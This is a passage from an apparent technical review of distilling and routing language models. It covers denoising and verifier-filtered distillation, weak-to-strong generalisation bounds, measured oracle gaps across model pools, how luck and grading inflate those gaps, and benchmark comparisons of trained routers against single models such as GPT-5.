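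In the denoising test, 100 simulated experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly when it picked its most likely answer, but only about 20% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. The experts' errors were independent by design, which made the test far more favourable than one with real frontier models would be. In the selection test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, but the student model became almost perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

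Generalisation, in which a student answers questions that none of its experts could, was harder. For example, if one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that writer was born, a student that learned from both might work out where the book's author was born. A Llama model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. It answered more than 60% when it wrote down the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down this step turns generalisation into selection, because some expert knew each step.

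Generalisation could let a student exceed the limit on routers. Cunningham's strictest definition of superhuman performance requires a model to beat the best human answer to each question, which is close to beating the oracle. According to Cunningham, reducing noise and combining specialities aren't enough to meet this definition, but filling gaps between the experts' knowledge could be enough.

### Keeping only verified outputs

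A verifier lets the student copy something better than the teacher. The developer asks the teacher for several answers to each problem, discards the ones that fail a test and trains the student on the rest. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a formula for a model that learns from its own filtered answers, and the same formula works for a teacher's:

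p′(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) × a(x, y),

where p is the original distribution of answers and a is 1 for an answer that passes the test and 0 for one that fails. If the teacher solves a problem on 20% of its attempts and the test is perfect, every answer that remains is right. A student that imitates the filtered answers exactly will solve that problem every time.

The gain from filtering is certain only on the training problems. New problems come with no filtered answers to copy, so the student has to learn something from the training problems that also works on new ones. Problems that the teacher never solves drop out of the training data, leaving too many easy ones. Answers that are right for the wrong reasons may also pass the filter.

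An imperfect test does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a test passes every right answer and 20% of wrong ones. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, about 92% of the answers that pass are right. If the teacher is right only 5% of the time, that share falls to about 21%, so the student learns mostly from wrong answers.

### Using what the student already knew

Before distillation, a student has usually learned a great deal from its own pretraining, and this can help it to ignore some of its teacher's errors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out to explain an experiment in which GPT-4 learned from the labels of a much weaker model, at the level of GPT-2, and outperformed it. For tasks with numerical answers, they prove that

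student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

Both errors are average squared distances from the truth. The misfit is the average squared distance between the student and the teacher after training. If the teacher's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

The proof is geometric. The functions the student could learn form a region, and training picks the point in it closest to the teacher. Suppose the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the truth lies inside it. A version of Pythagoras's theorem then shows that the student is closer to the truth than the teacher is, because the student couldn't represent part of the teacher's error and so didn't learn it.

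The region is convex if the developer trains only the network's last layer, as some do. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification, with an additional error term for some cases where the region isn't convex. The other condition, that the student can represent the truth, is harder to check. If the student can't, a large misfit may just mean that it has learned badly. If the student can copy the teacher exactly, the misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees no gain, so greater capacity can be a disadvantage if the student uses it to copy the teacher's errors.

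Limited data can prevent exact copying too. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression with a teacher and a student that have the same capacity and training rule. The student sees only the teacher's predictions on m new inputs. It can outperform the teacher when m is large enough for it to learn the task but not so large that it also learns the teacher's noise. The best range for m depends on how noisy the teacher's original labels were and how the inputs vary.

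A company that distils a frontier model usually has a student that is weaker overall and so has less to contribute, but the student may still be better at particular things. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a task that requires two correct decisions. The teacher gets each one right 83% of the time, so it succeeds 69% of the time. The student starts at 99% on one decision and 10% on the other, so it succeeds 9.9% of the time.

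If distillation repairs the student's weak decision much faster than it erodes the strong one, the student's success rate rises to 82% before falling back to the teacher's 69%. Zhong and colleagues chose the two speeds for illustration, but they saw a similar rise and fall in language-model students on simulated household tasks. To preserve the gain, they stopped the teacher from correcting choices that had led to success. The method therefore relies on the student's own strengths and on a verifier that checks whether each attempt succeeded. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) also reports a student that beat its teacher, by 76.1% to 73.8%, whereas a student trained with ordinary on-policy distillation did not.

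### Can copying add information?

A common argument against all this is that copying can't create information. It has a precise form, the data processing inequality. Let X be the truth about a task, D the training data and Z the trained student. If the student learns about X only through D, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Li and colleagues use this to explain why models that repeatedly train on their own outputs tend to get worse. Random sampling gives such a model more varied answers to learn from, but no information about which ones are right.

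The inequality limits information but not accuracy. A teacher that gets every yes-or-no question wrong has an accuracy of zero, but its answers contain all the information needed to get every question right. The three teachers' vote is more accurate than any of them, even though it contains no information beyond their answers. Averaging out errors only makes better use of the information the teachers supply. The same is true of joining specialists, unless the developer uses test results to decide which teacher to trust on each subject, which adds outside information.

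A verifier always adds outside information if its verdicts reveal something about the truth that the data doesn't. If S stands for those verdicts, Li and colleagues show that the limit rises to

I(X; D, S) = I(X; D) + I(X; S | D).

The last term is the information the verdicts add to the data. It is zero if the judge's verdicts follow from the teacher's answers alone. The student's pretraining can raise the limit in the same way, because it contains information from text the teacher didn't write. Zeinalpour and Najafi's student has no such pretraining, so its gain comes only from filtering the teacher's predictions.

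Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, raise a deeper objection to the popular claim. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess from only the rules and games against itself. The usual measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power. By those measures, AlphaZero gained almost no information, because the rules already determine the best moves. But a learner with limited computing power gains new knowledge by working out the consequences of the rules. AlphaZero also fits Li and colleagues' account, if the rules that decide who won count as a verifier.

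Finzi and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text can learn reasoning that the text's writer didn't have to do. A detective writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a model that predicts the murderer's name has to reason from the clues. In experiments with simple simulated systems, models learned methods of inference that the program generating the data never used. Finzi and colleagues also propose a measure of how much structure a model has learned, but it doesn't show whether that structure will help with any particular task.

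## The gain available from perfect choice

Researchers measured the oracle gap on many pools of models in 2026 and found values from under one percentage point to over 30. The widest gaps come from pools of weak models. Part of the gap is often luck, which no router could exploit.

### Measured gaps

Josef Chen tested the largest pool, with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, the best single model scored 83.6% and the oracle 94.8%. All 67 models missed the same 17 problems, so the all-wrong rate, β, was 5.2%. He also tested smaller pools on hard programming problems, exam questions and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

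*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks covering coding, science, medicine and other subjects. Its oracle picks the model with the best chance of answering correctly, so it can still be wrong. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 615 open-ended questions from business-school cases.

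| Study | Models | Test | Grading | Best single model | Oracle | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josef Chen | 67 | MATH-500, 330 problems | Answer key | 83.6% | 94.8% | 11.2 |
| Josef Chen | 18 | Programming, 63 problems | Software tests | 82.5% | 92.1% | 9.6 |
| Josef Chen | 52 | GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice, 130 questions | Answer key | 84.6% | 100% | 15.4 |
| Josef Chen | 15 | MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 200 questions | Answer key | 85.0% | 97.0% | 12.0 |
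| Josef Chen | 15 | Mix of four easier benchmarks, 480 questions | Answer key | 92.3% | 96.7% | 4.4 |
| Patel and colleagues | 3 | Business cases, 615 questions | AI judge, partial credit | 88.4% | 92.8% | 4.4 |
| Fowler and colleagues | 21 | Average of 16 benchmarks | Answer keys and software tests | 82.4% | 88.8% | 6.4 |

Some of these figures are based on very few problems. Only five programming problems were solved by none of the 18 models, which gives a β of 7.9% with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 17.6%. For MATH-500, the interval is 3.0% to 8.1%.

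For every GPQA question, at least one of the 52 models answered correctly, so the gap there equals the best model's error rate. Josef Chen left the newest reasoning models out of that pool because his budget ran out before they had answered every question. A stronger best model would have narrowed the gap. In Fowler and colleagues' pool, the best model scored 94.0% on GPQA-Diamond and their oracle scored 99.0%, a gap of 5 points.

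Fowler and colleagues report that perfect choice would reduce errors by 54% on average. They average the percentage reductions from each benchmark, which gives a lot of weight to benchmarks with few errors left. On one coding benchmark, accuracy rises from 95.1% to 99.3%, an 86% reduction in errors. The average error rate falls from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of 36%. The paper's subtitle claims that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, but that figure doesn't apply to a router because it also assumes that a perfect, free judge picks from several attempts by every model.

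The business scores give partial credit for each item on a grading checklist. When an answer had to satisfy the whole checklist, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, dropped from 88.4% to 49.6%. Patel and colleagues report that fewer than 7% of the questions were failed by all three models, and conclude that the models mostly have the required knowledge between them but often leave something out. An orchestrator that combined the three answers might therefore gain more than a router that picked one.

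Gaps are usually wider in pools of weaker models, because the best model leaves more problems for the others to solve. Shihab and colleagues' eight small open models had gaps of 20.0 points on GSM8K and 30.7 on MMLU, where the best model scored only 60.7%. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) reports a gap of 27.8 points on GPQA-Diamond for four open models, the best of which scored 51.0%. These results are weak evidence about a pool of frontier models, which have much less room to improve.

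### Answer format and grading

The form of a question can change β even when its content stays the same. Josef Chen removed the answer options from 79 GPQA questions and asked the models to write their own answers, which a panel of five AI judges graded. At least one model had answered each question correctly when the options were given, but every model failed on 10 of the 79 without them. This raised β from about 0 to 12.7%, with a confidence interval from 6.2% to 22.0%.

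Without the options, a model can no longer guess among four answers or recognise a right answer that it couldn't have produced, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. The grading also changed, from a program that matched letters to a panel of judges, although the judges mostly agreed with one another.

The best model's accuracy fell too, from 91% to 77%. Removing the options therefore hardly changed how much a perfect router could gain over the best model, which was about 9 points with the options and about 10 without them. But a developer whose users ask open questions could badly overestimate a perfect router's accuracy by measuring it on a multiple-choice test.

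Grading errors also affect the oracle. It needs only one model to pass, so accepting wrong answers raises its score more than any single model's. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers at random and 20 models all miss a question, at least one will pass 64% of the time. Josef Chen's first grading program had trouble reading long answers. Correcting it changed the models' accuracies by an average of 5 points, and one model's by 26, more than any gap in the table above.

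Strict limits on answer length can make problems look harder than they are. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, an AI judge marked all four models in a pool wrong on 17.0% of 51,689 questions, but the length limit had cut off 65% of the answers on MMLU and 57% on MedQA. The judge's marks gave a β of 20.5% on MMLU, yet the largest model alone matched the answer key on 82.1% of the questions where a program could read its answer. This suggests that the true β on MMLU is below 18%.

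On MedQA, the judge's estimate of β was only 3.0%, while the paper gives about 16.7% using the answer key. The 16.7% is the largest model's error rate. The other three models probably answered some of the questions it missed correctly, so the true β is likely lower.

A limit on answer length can also change the gap. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found a gap of 16.9 points on GSM8K when they limited answers to 256 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, most of the models could solve most of the problems, and the gap was only 3.5 points. On the harder MATH-500, the gap grew with the limit and reached 12.8 points. Even the longest limit cut off Qwen-3 32B on 59.7% of the GPQA questions, so part of the 27.8-point gap on that benchmark may depend on which models finished their answers.

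### How luck widens the gap

Suppose 52 models all correctly answer the same 80% of a four-option test and guess at random on the rest. Each model scores 85% on average. No model is a better choice than any other on any question, so a router can't improve on that average. But the chance that all 52 guess wrong on a question is 0.75⁵², or less than one in a million, so the oracle scores 100%.

That is an apparent gap of 15 points, close to the 15.4 points Josef Chen measured on GPQA with 52 models. Some of his gap may come from knowledge, since real models don't guess at random and some know things that others don't. A gap of about 10 points remained without answer options, which also suggests that guessing doesn't explain all of it. But he didn't repeat the runs, so his data can't separate knowledge from luck.

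Running each model several times helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Imagine 21 models that each have a 50% chance of solving a problem:

| Runs per model | Average score of the luckiest model | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | 50% |
| 10 | About 79% | 50% |
| 100 | About 59% | 50% |

An oracle built from these results picks the model with the highest score, and luck has usually raised that score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

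If L equally good models each run G times, the inflation is roughly proportional to

σ√(ln L / G),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the inflation, while adding more models increases it slowly. There is no inflation on problems that every model always solves or always misses, because σ is zero.

Fowler and colleagues found that this effect raised their uncorrected accuracy estimates by up to 8.7%. To correct for it, they measured how the oracle's score fell as they used more runs and extrapolated to an unlimited number. They also fitted a statistical model of each question's difficulty and each model's strengths. They had ten runs per model, but their simulations suggested that the simplest extrapolation needs about 50, so the result depends partly on the shape of the curve they assumed. Their average gap of 6.4 points already includes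 the correction.

Teng-Ruei Chen measured the effect of luck more directly, using 30 answers per question from each of 11 open models to separate the advantage of specialist models from the luck of single answers. The current version of the paper compares three scores. The middle column below shows the score from always picking the model with the highest success rate on each question. The last column shows how often at least one model would be right if each answered once, independently.

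| Test | Best single model | Best model for each question | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| MATH-500 | 82.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% |

The difference between the last two columns is luck that a router can't use. It makes up about 41% of the oracle gap on MATH-500, 12% on GSM8K and 14% on GPQA-Diamond. These shares are probably a little low, because the winner's curse still inflates the middle column.

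The 32 points between the first two columns on GPQA-Diamond may not reflect specialism either. Eight of the 11 models scored below 29%, and random guessing would score 25%. The models also ran at a low temperature, 0.2, so a model could repeat the same lucky guess 30 times. Such a guess would look just like knowledge in this data, but a router couldn't predict it for a new question.

### Noise or specialism

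Two studies seem to disagree about how much of the gap is real. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) attributes most of one gap to luck, while Lu and colleagues found that nearly all of another survived repeated sampling.

Cakiroglu and colleagues trained five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed. Each copy then answered each of 240 test problems 16 times. A copy covered a problem if its success rate was at least 10%, which meant two or more right answers out of 16. Choosing the best copy for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more of the problems than the best single copy.

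To see how much of this gap luck could produce, they pooled the 80 results for each problem, split them randomly into five groups of 16 and recalculated the gap. This kept each problem's difficulty but removed any differences between the copies. Over 2,000 repetitions, the average gap was 9.6 points, or 85% of the original. The remaining 1.7 points were not statistically significant.

When they used half of each copy's answers to choose the best copy and the other half to score it, the gap shrank to 2.0 points. When they collected 64 new answers per copy instead of 16, the ordinary gap fell from 11.3 points to 5.8, and random redistribution reproduced 4.7 of those 5.8 points.

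These tests can miss small differences. In simulations with a true gap of about 5 points, they detected the gap only half the time with 16 answers per copy and 90% of the time with 64.

Lu and colleagues labelled each of nine models right or wrong on each question from a single answer, then checked those labels against the majority result of ten answers. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. Their best router scored 68.4%, so about 93% of the gap between that router and the oracle remained.

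Requiring a model to solve a problem in most of its attempts removes a lot of luck. If nine models each have a 30% chance of solving a problem and each tries once, there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds. If each tries ten times, the chance that at least one succeeds six or more times is only about 35%. If most of Lu and colleagues' gap had come from problems like this, the oracle's score would have fallen much further.

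The two studies differ most in their choice of models. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same problems, so the copies were unlikely to develop different strengths. Lu and colleagues used models that differed from one another, as the models in a commercial pool usually do.

The scoring rules and baselines also differ. One extra right answer out of 16 can lift a copy over a 10% threshold, while a majority of ten is harder to reach by chance. Cakiroglu and colleagues compared the oracle with the best single copy, whereas the 93% figure comes from comparing it with the best router. The two results are compatible because near-identical models can appear to specialise when they don't, while different models can have strengths and weaknesses that persist from run to run.

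Further experiments by Cakiroglu and colleagues support this explanation. They trained one copy on geometry and another on a broader set of visual mathematics problems. The copies showed little sign of specializing after light training, but longer training on more examples made each better than the other on its own kind of problem. The gap was then 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 from random redistribution, and none of the 2,000 random redistributions produced a gap that large.

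But a difference that persists from run to run may still be impossible to predict from the question. *VidRouteBench* (2026) studied this using different video generation settings. Choosing the best setting for each prompt on one run and scoring it on another preserved 47% of the original gap, and part of that advantage was predictable from the prompt. The same analysis found almost no predictable specialization among twelve commercial models on RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers.

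### How much is task type

If models specialise, the simplest pattern would be by type of task, with one model better at coding and another at mathematics, for example. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, tested this with 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered 98 questions in each of three languages (Korean, English and Hindi), 294 in total, covering seven types of task such as coding, mathematics and extracting data from documents.

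On the first run, the best single model got 249 questions right and the oracle got 280, a gap of 31. Lee chose the best model for each task type and used it for every question of that type. This lookup table got 268 right, recovering 19 of the 31, or 61.3%. Nine of the remaining 12 were coding questions. Choosing a separate model for each combination of task type and language recovered only three more.

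Lee ran everything again with the same settings. Although the temperature was zero, 5.37% of individual results changed between right and wrong. Counting an answer as right only if it was right both times reduced the gap to 29 questions, and the lookup table recovered 21 of them, or 72.4%.

The main weakness is that Lee used the same questions to choose the models for the table and to measure the table's accuracy, so the winner's curse applies here too. Suppose all 14 models were equally good, with an 85% chance of answering each question correctly and independent errors. Choosing the highest scorer on each set of 42 questions would still appear to beat the best single model by about 15 questions, even though the true gain would be zero.

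Real models tend to miss the same questions, which would make this false gain smaller. But each task type contains only 14 distinct questions, repeated in three languages, which would make it larger. The second run tests whether a model gives the same result on the same question, not whether it would do well on new questions of that type, so it doesn't solve the problem. Each type's questions also came from a single source, so the table may reflect which models suit a particular benchmark rather than a kind of work.

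Lee's evidence on cost is stronger. The final version of the table treats close results as ties and picks the cheaper model. It answered 262 questions correctly in both runs for $3.33 per run, while the best single model answered 245 for $7.69. The gain of 17 questions could shrink or disappear on new data, but the 57% saving is much larger than the changes in cost between the two runs.

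## Trained routers in controlled tests

Lee's lookup table requires each question to be labelled with its task type. A trained router infers the type from the question itself, and could in principle draw finer distinctions, such as between two kinds of geometry problem that suit different models. In controlled tests, though, the best routers beat the best single model by only a few percentage points, and sometimes not at all. Most of the gain seems to come from recognising broad types of question.

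### How a router learns to choose

A developer starts with a record of which models solved each of several thousand problems. An encoder, usually a small language model, turns the text of each problem into a list of several hundred numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. The router learns to predict each model's chance of success from those numbers. Given a new problem, it encodes the text and picks the model with the highest predicted chance of success, p. If cost matters, it picks the model with the highest value of (1 − λ)p − λc, where c is the model's cost and λ is the weight given to cost.

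The nearest-neighbour router is the simplest kind. It finds the k problems in the record that are most similar to the new one and counts how many of them each model solved. Suppose k is 10, and model A solved eight of the ten while model B solved seven. The router estimates their chances of solving the new problem at 80% and 70% and, ignoring cost, picks A. If A's cost is 1 and B's is 0.1, setting λ to 0.2 gives A a value of 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 and B a value of 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54, so the router picks B.

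With only ten neighbours, luck can easily reverse a one-problem difference between two models, so the router will often switch to a worse model. A larger k gives steadier estimates but includes problems that are less similar to the new one. If k covers the whole record, every new problem has the same neighbours and the router always picks the best single model.

Other routers sort the recorded problems into clusters and use the model that did best in each, or train a neural network to make the predictions. Some also fine-tune the encoder so that it learns to distinguish problems that suit different models. Early routers such as RouteLLM chose only between a strong model and a weak one, a design better suited to saving money than to improving accuracy.

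### Twenty-one methods with similar accuracy

Developers of new routing methods usually claim to beat older ones, but they test their methods on different models and questions. Lu and colleagues compared 21 methods under the same conditions, with six encoders and five benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks already existed. The researchers built the fifth, Nine-by-30k, by running nine models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B, on about 31,000 questions from 57 datasets.

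The top five methods on each benchmark were within 0.22 percentage points of each other on average, and none of the differences that could be tested were statistically significant. The nearest-neighbour router was in the top three on every benchmark. Including cost in the score didn't separate the leading methods either. Even the best combinations of method and encoder were 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than the oracle.

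Lu and colleagues don't list the best single model's accuracy on each benchmark, but their other results allow an estimate. On four of the benchmarks, some routers got exactly the same score with different encoders, as they would if they sent every question to one model. On RouterBench, that score was 80.27%, 11.4 points below the oracle. This matches the smallest gap between the oracle and the best single model that Lu and colleagues report, so 80.27% is very probably the best model's accuracy. The estimates for Nine-by-30k, R2-Bench and CARROT/SPROUT are less certain, because the repeated score could belong to a model that wasn't quite the best. For EmbedLLM, the best router's gain over the best model is the oracle's lead over that model minus its lead over the router.

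| Benchmark | Best single model (estimated) | Best routing method | Gain (points) | Share of oracle gap gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 80.3% | 80.4% | 0.1 | 1% |
| R2-Bench | 81.1% | 82.1% | 1.0 | 7% |
| Nine-by-30k | 67.3% | 68.4% | 1.0 | 7% |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 84.8% | 86.9% | 2.0 | 16% |
| EmbedLLM | 60.8% | 67.5% | 6.7 | 18% |

Routers can therefore beat the best single model, but they usually achieve only a small part of the gain possible from choosing the best model for each question. On RouterBench, seven of the 21 methods did worse than the best single model. The large gain on EmbedLLM comes from a pool of open models whose best member gets about 39% of the questions wrong.

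Some pairs of routers with similar scores picked different models on up to 70% of questions. Their scores were still similar because usually both models were right or both were wrong, and on the remaining disagreements each router was right about as often as the other. In the median pair, exactly one router was right on 10% to 23% of disagreements, depending on the benchmark, and the net advantage to either was at most 2.4%.

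Questions that few models could answer made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the routers' accuracy shortfall against the oracle, depending on the benchmark.

Lu and colleagues then tried to improve eight of the routers with more data, a larger encoder and fine-tuning. They increased the training set from 23,027 questions to 302,371 and the encoder from about 110 million parameters to 340 million. The test questions stayed the same.

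| Change | Average accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.14% | – |
| Larger encoder | 68.27% | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.56% | 0.42 |
| More data | 68.61% | 0.47 |
| More data and fine-tuning | 69.33% | 1.19 |
| All three | 69.38% | 1.24 |

With all three changes, the routers were about two points more accurate than the estimated best single model, but 13.3 points less accurate than the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router that used the extra data and the larger encoder, without fine-tuning, also scored 69.38%.

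### Routers compared with GPT-5

None of the nine models in that pool came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Gemini line. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested routers that chose among 13 larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They trained the routers on 70% of the questions from ten benchmarks, tested them on the other 30%, and averaged the results over five random splits. GPT-5 was the best single model.

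| System | Average accuracy | Difference from GPT-5 (points) | Cost compared with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers-Pro | 68.6% | +2.6 | 6% more |
| GraphRouter | 67.8% | +1.8 | 20% more |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | +1.7 | 11% less |
| GPT-5 alone | 66.0% | – | – |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | −6.3 | 53% less |
| HybridLLM | 57.6% | −8.4 | 85% less |
| OpenRouter, nine benchmarks | 49.7% | −15.9 | 23% less |

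Avengers-Pro, the most accurate router, is the clustering method from *Beyond GPT-5*, and some researchers worked on both papers. At a cheaper setting, it matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, although Li and colleagues picked that setting after seeing the test results.

Most of Avengers-Pro's gain in accuracy over GPT-5 comes from one benchmark, a version of SWE-bench in which GPT-5 fixed only 16.7% of the bugs and Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 35.3%. Avengers-Pro fixed 35.2%, presumably by sending most of these tasks to Claude or to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did almost as well. Without SWE-bench, its lead over GPT-5 shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.9. GPT-5 was easily the best model on the other coding benchmark, so the format of the SWE-bench test may have held it back. A router can legitimately exploit such a weakness, but the gain may not carry over to coding in general.

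GraphRouter's lead is also doubtful because its score on one benchmark, Arena-Hard, may not be comparable with the other models' scores. At its cheapest setting, GraphRouter's costs and scores on nine of the other benchmarks are nearly identical to those of Qwen3-235B, an inexpensive open model, so it was probably sending almost every request to that model. On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests that an AI judge grades, the cost is also the same, but GraphRouter scores 85.1% and Qwen3-235B only 74.2%. The researchers may have processed the two sets of grades differently. GraphRouter also does unusually well on Arena-Hard at its most accurate setting. Without that benchmark, its lead over GPT-5 falls to 0.2 points and RouteLLM's to 0.7.

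FrugalGPT and HybridLLM, which are designed to save money, could call only GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B. OpenRouter's automatic router, a commercial product, chose from its own larger pool, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did worse than GPT-5 on all nine benchmarks it could run. Picking at random from the 13 models in the main pool would have scored about 55% on those nine, more than OpenRouter's 49.7%. The test used the version available in late 2025, so it doesn't show how well the current product works.

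Li and colleagues also tested five routers on 20 small models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters each. The best single model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 68.0% over 15 benchmarks. Four routers beat it, scoring from 70.3% to 71.9%, while the fifth scored 61.3%. Always using the best model for each benchmark would have scored 73.1%, slightly more than the best router. The same method would have scored 69.2% with the larger models, again slightly more than the best router.

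Those benchmark-by-benchmark figures are slightly too high, because the models were chosen using the test results. But they suggest that the routers gained mainly by recognising what kind of test a question came from. On questions that at most three of the 20 small models could answer, one leading router picked a correct model only 24.6% of the time and another 23.2%. The oracle scored 91.6% overall.

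Josef Chen found an even smaller gain when he tested four routers on a pool of 15 models. The best router reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. His test sets for a pool of that size had at most 480 questions, so the difference is probably no more than two or three answers. A language model acting as a router chose the best single model every time, so its accuracy was the same.

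### Training without an answer key

All these routers learned from graded outcomes, which many developers don't have for their own users' questions. *Routing with Generated Data* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a router could learn from questions and answers that another model had generated. This is the closest test so far of whether a router can learn from other models' outputs alone.

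Gemini 2.5 Flash first wrote a short description of each subject from five example questions. A generator model then used the descriptions to write 5,000 multiple-choice questions with answers for each of four benchmarks. Every model in the pool answered these questions, and the routers trained on the results. Niu and colleagues then tested the routers on real questions. They compared three generators: Gemini 2.5 Flash, the open model Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Exaone 3.5, with 7.8 billion parameters.

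Some routers, such as LLMRank, scored the models against the generator's answers. The researchers' own router, CASCAL, did not use those answers and instead scored each model by its agreement with the others, with more weight on agreement with confident models. The table shows how accurate LLMRank and CASCAL were when they picked one model for each question from each of two pools of six. The models in one pool had 27 to 120 billion parameters, and those in the other had 7 to 9 billion.

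| Training questions | LLMRank, large models | CASCAL, large models | LLMRank, small models | CASCAL, small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 65.6% | 62.2% | 48.8% | 46.6% |
| From Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.3% | 58.3% | 49.1% | 47.7% |
| From Qwen3-32B | 59.1% | 58.4% | 47.4% | 46.3% |
| From Exaone 3.5 | 57.1% | 57.7% | 41.0% | 42.7% |
| Best single model, no router | 61.7% | 61.7% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

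With real questions and answers, LLMRank beat the best large model, GPT-OSS-120B, by 3.9 points. With generated questions, neither router in the table beat the best single model in either pool. A version of CASCAL that used Gemini's answers scored 62.0%, 0.3 points above GPT-OSS-120B. Among the small models, Qwen3-8B was the best on all four benchmarks, and no router that picked one model beat it, even with real answers.

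CASCAL can also ask three models and combine their answers. With Gemini's questions, this version scored 63.1% on the large pool, 1.4 points more than GPT-OSS-120B alone. But this version needs three answers to every question, so it is a vote among chosen models and not a router in the sense used here.

One of two faults in the generated data was that weaker generators often answered their own questions incorrectly. Niu and colleagues found that, on questions written to resemble MMLU-Pro, Exaone's answers matched those of a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, 65.6% of the time, and Qwen3-32B's matched 75.1% of the time. A router that treats such answers as correct will often credit the wrong models.

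The questions also failed to show which of the large models were stronger. The researchers ranked the models by their performance on generated questions and on real ones, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For the large models, τ averaged 0.30 with Gemini's questions, 0.03 with Qwen's and −0.14 with Exaone's. For the small models, it was between 0.74 and 0.84. The generated questions were probably too easy to separate the stronger models.

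CASCAL did better with harder questions. The researchers had Exaone write 20,000 questions per benchmark and kept those on which the two strongest models, and at most two others, gave the most common answer. When picking one model, CASCAL was 57.7% accurate with the original 5,000 questions, 58.9% with all 20,000, and 59.6% with the filtered set.

Agreement between models is also a poor substitute for an answer key. Using the same real questions, CASCAL scored 62.2% when it relied on agreement and 65.7% when it used the correct answers. MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, makes up a quarter of the average but accounted for half of this difference. Llama 3.3 70B scored 92.7% on MedMCQA, while the next best model scored 81.4%. When a specialist is the only model to get a question right, a router trained on agreement counts it as wrong, even though those are the questions that could let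 a router beat the best single model.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was not the best model even when it was new, and a stronger generator might write harder questions and answer them more accurately. In these tests, routers trained on data from better generators were usually better. But better questions alone wouldn't solve the problem with agreement, and a generator's answers can't reliably show where another model knows more than the generator.

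### Why the gains are small

The text of a problem may not reveal which model will solve it. For example, one strong model may get a date or a sum wrong that another gets right, with nothing in the question to indicate which will fail. Alternatively, the text may contain useful clues that current routers don't detect.

Many methods get similar results, which supports the first explanation. If the text contained strong clues, more powerful routers should outperform simple ones, and mostly they don't. In the tests on small models by Li and colleagues, a router with about 14 billion trainable parameters scored 71.88%, while a clustering method without any neural-network training scored 71.94%. Replacing the clustering method's 7-billion-parameter encoder with one of 23 million parameters lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 points.

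Lu and colleagues also measured how well routers rank the models on each question. Among pairs in which one model was right and the other wrong, they counted how often the router rated the right one as more likely to be correct. Guessing would score 50%. On Nine-by-30k, the nearest-neighbour router scored 66.5% and the other routers between 63.7% and 66.7%. Ranking the models by overall strength alone would do better than guessing, so little of these scores can come from telling individual questions apart.

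With enough data, a nearest-neighbour router can find many almost identical problems for every new one, and its accuracy should approach the best that its text encoding allows. Thirteen times as much data and a larger encoder raised its accuracy by only 0.49 points. This suggests a limit, though even 300,000 questions may be too few to provide such close matches when they come from 57 datasets on very different subjects.

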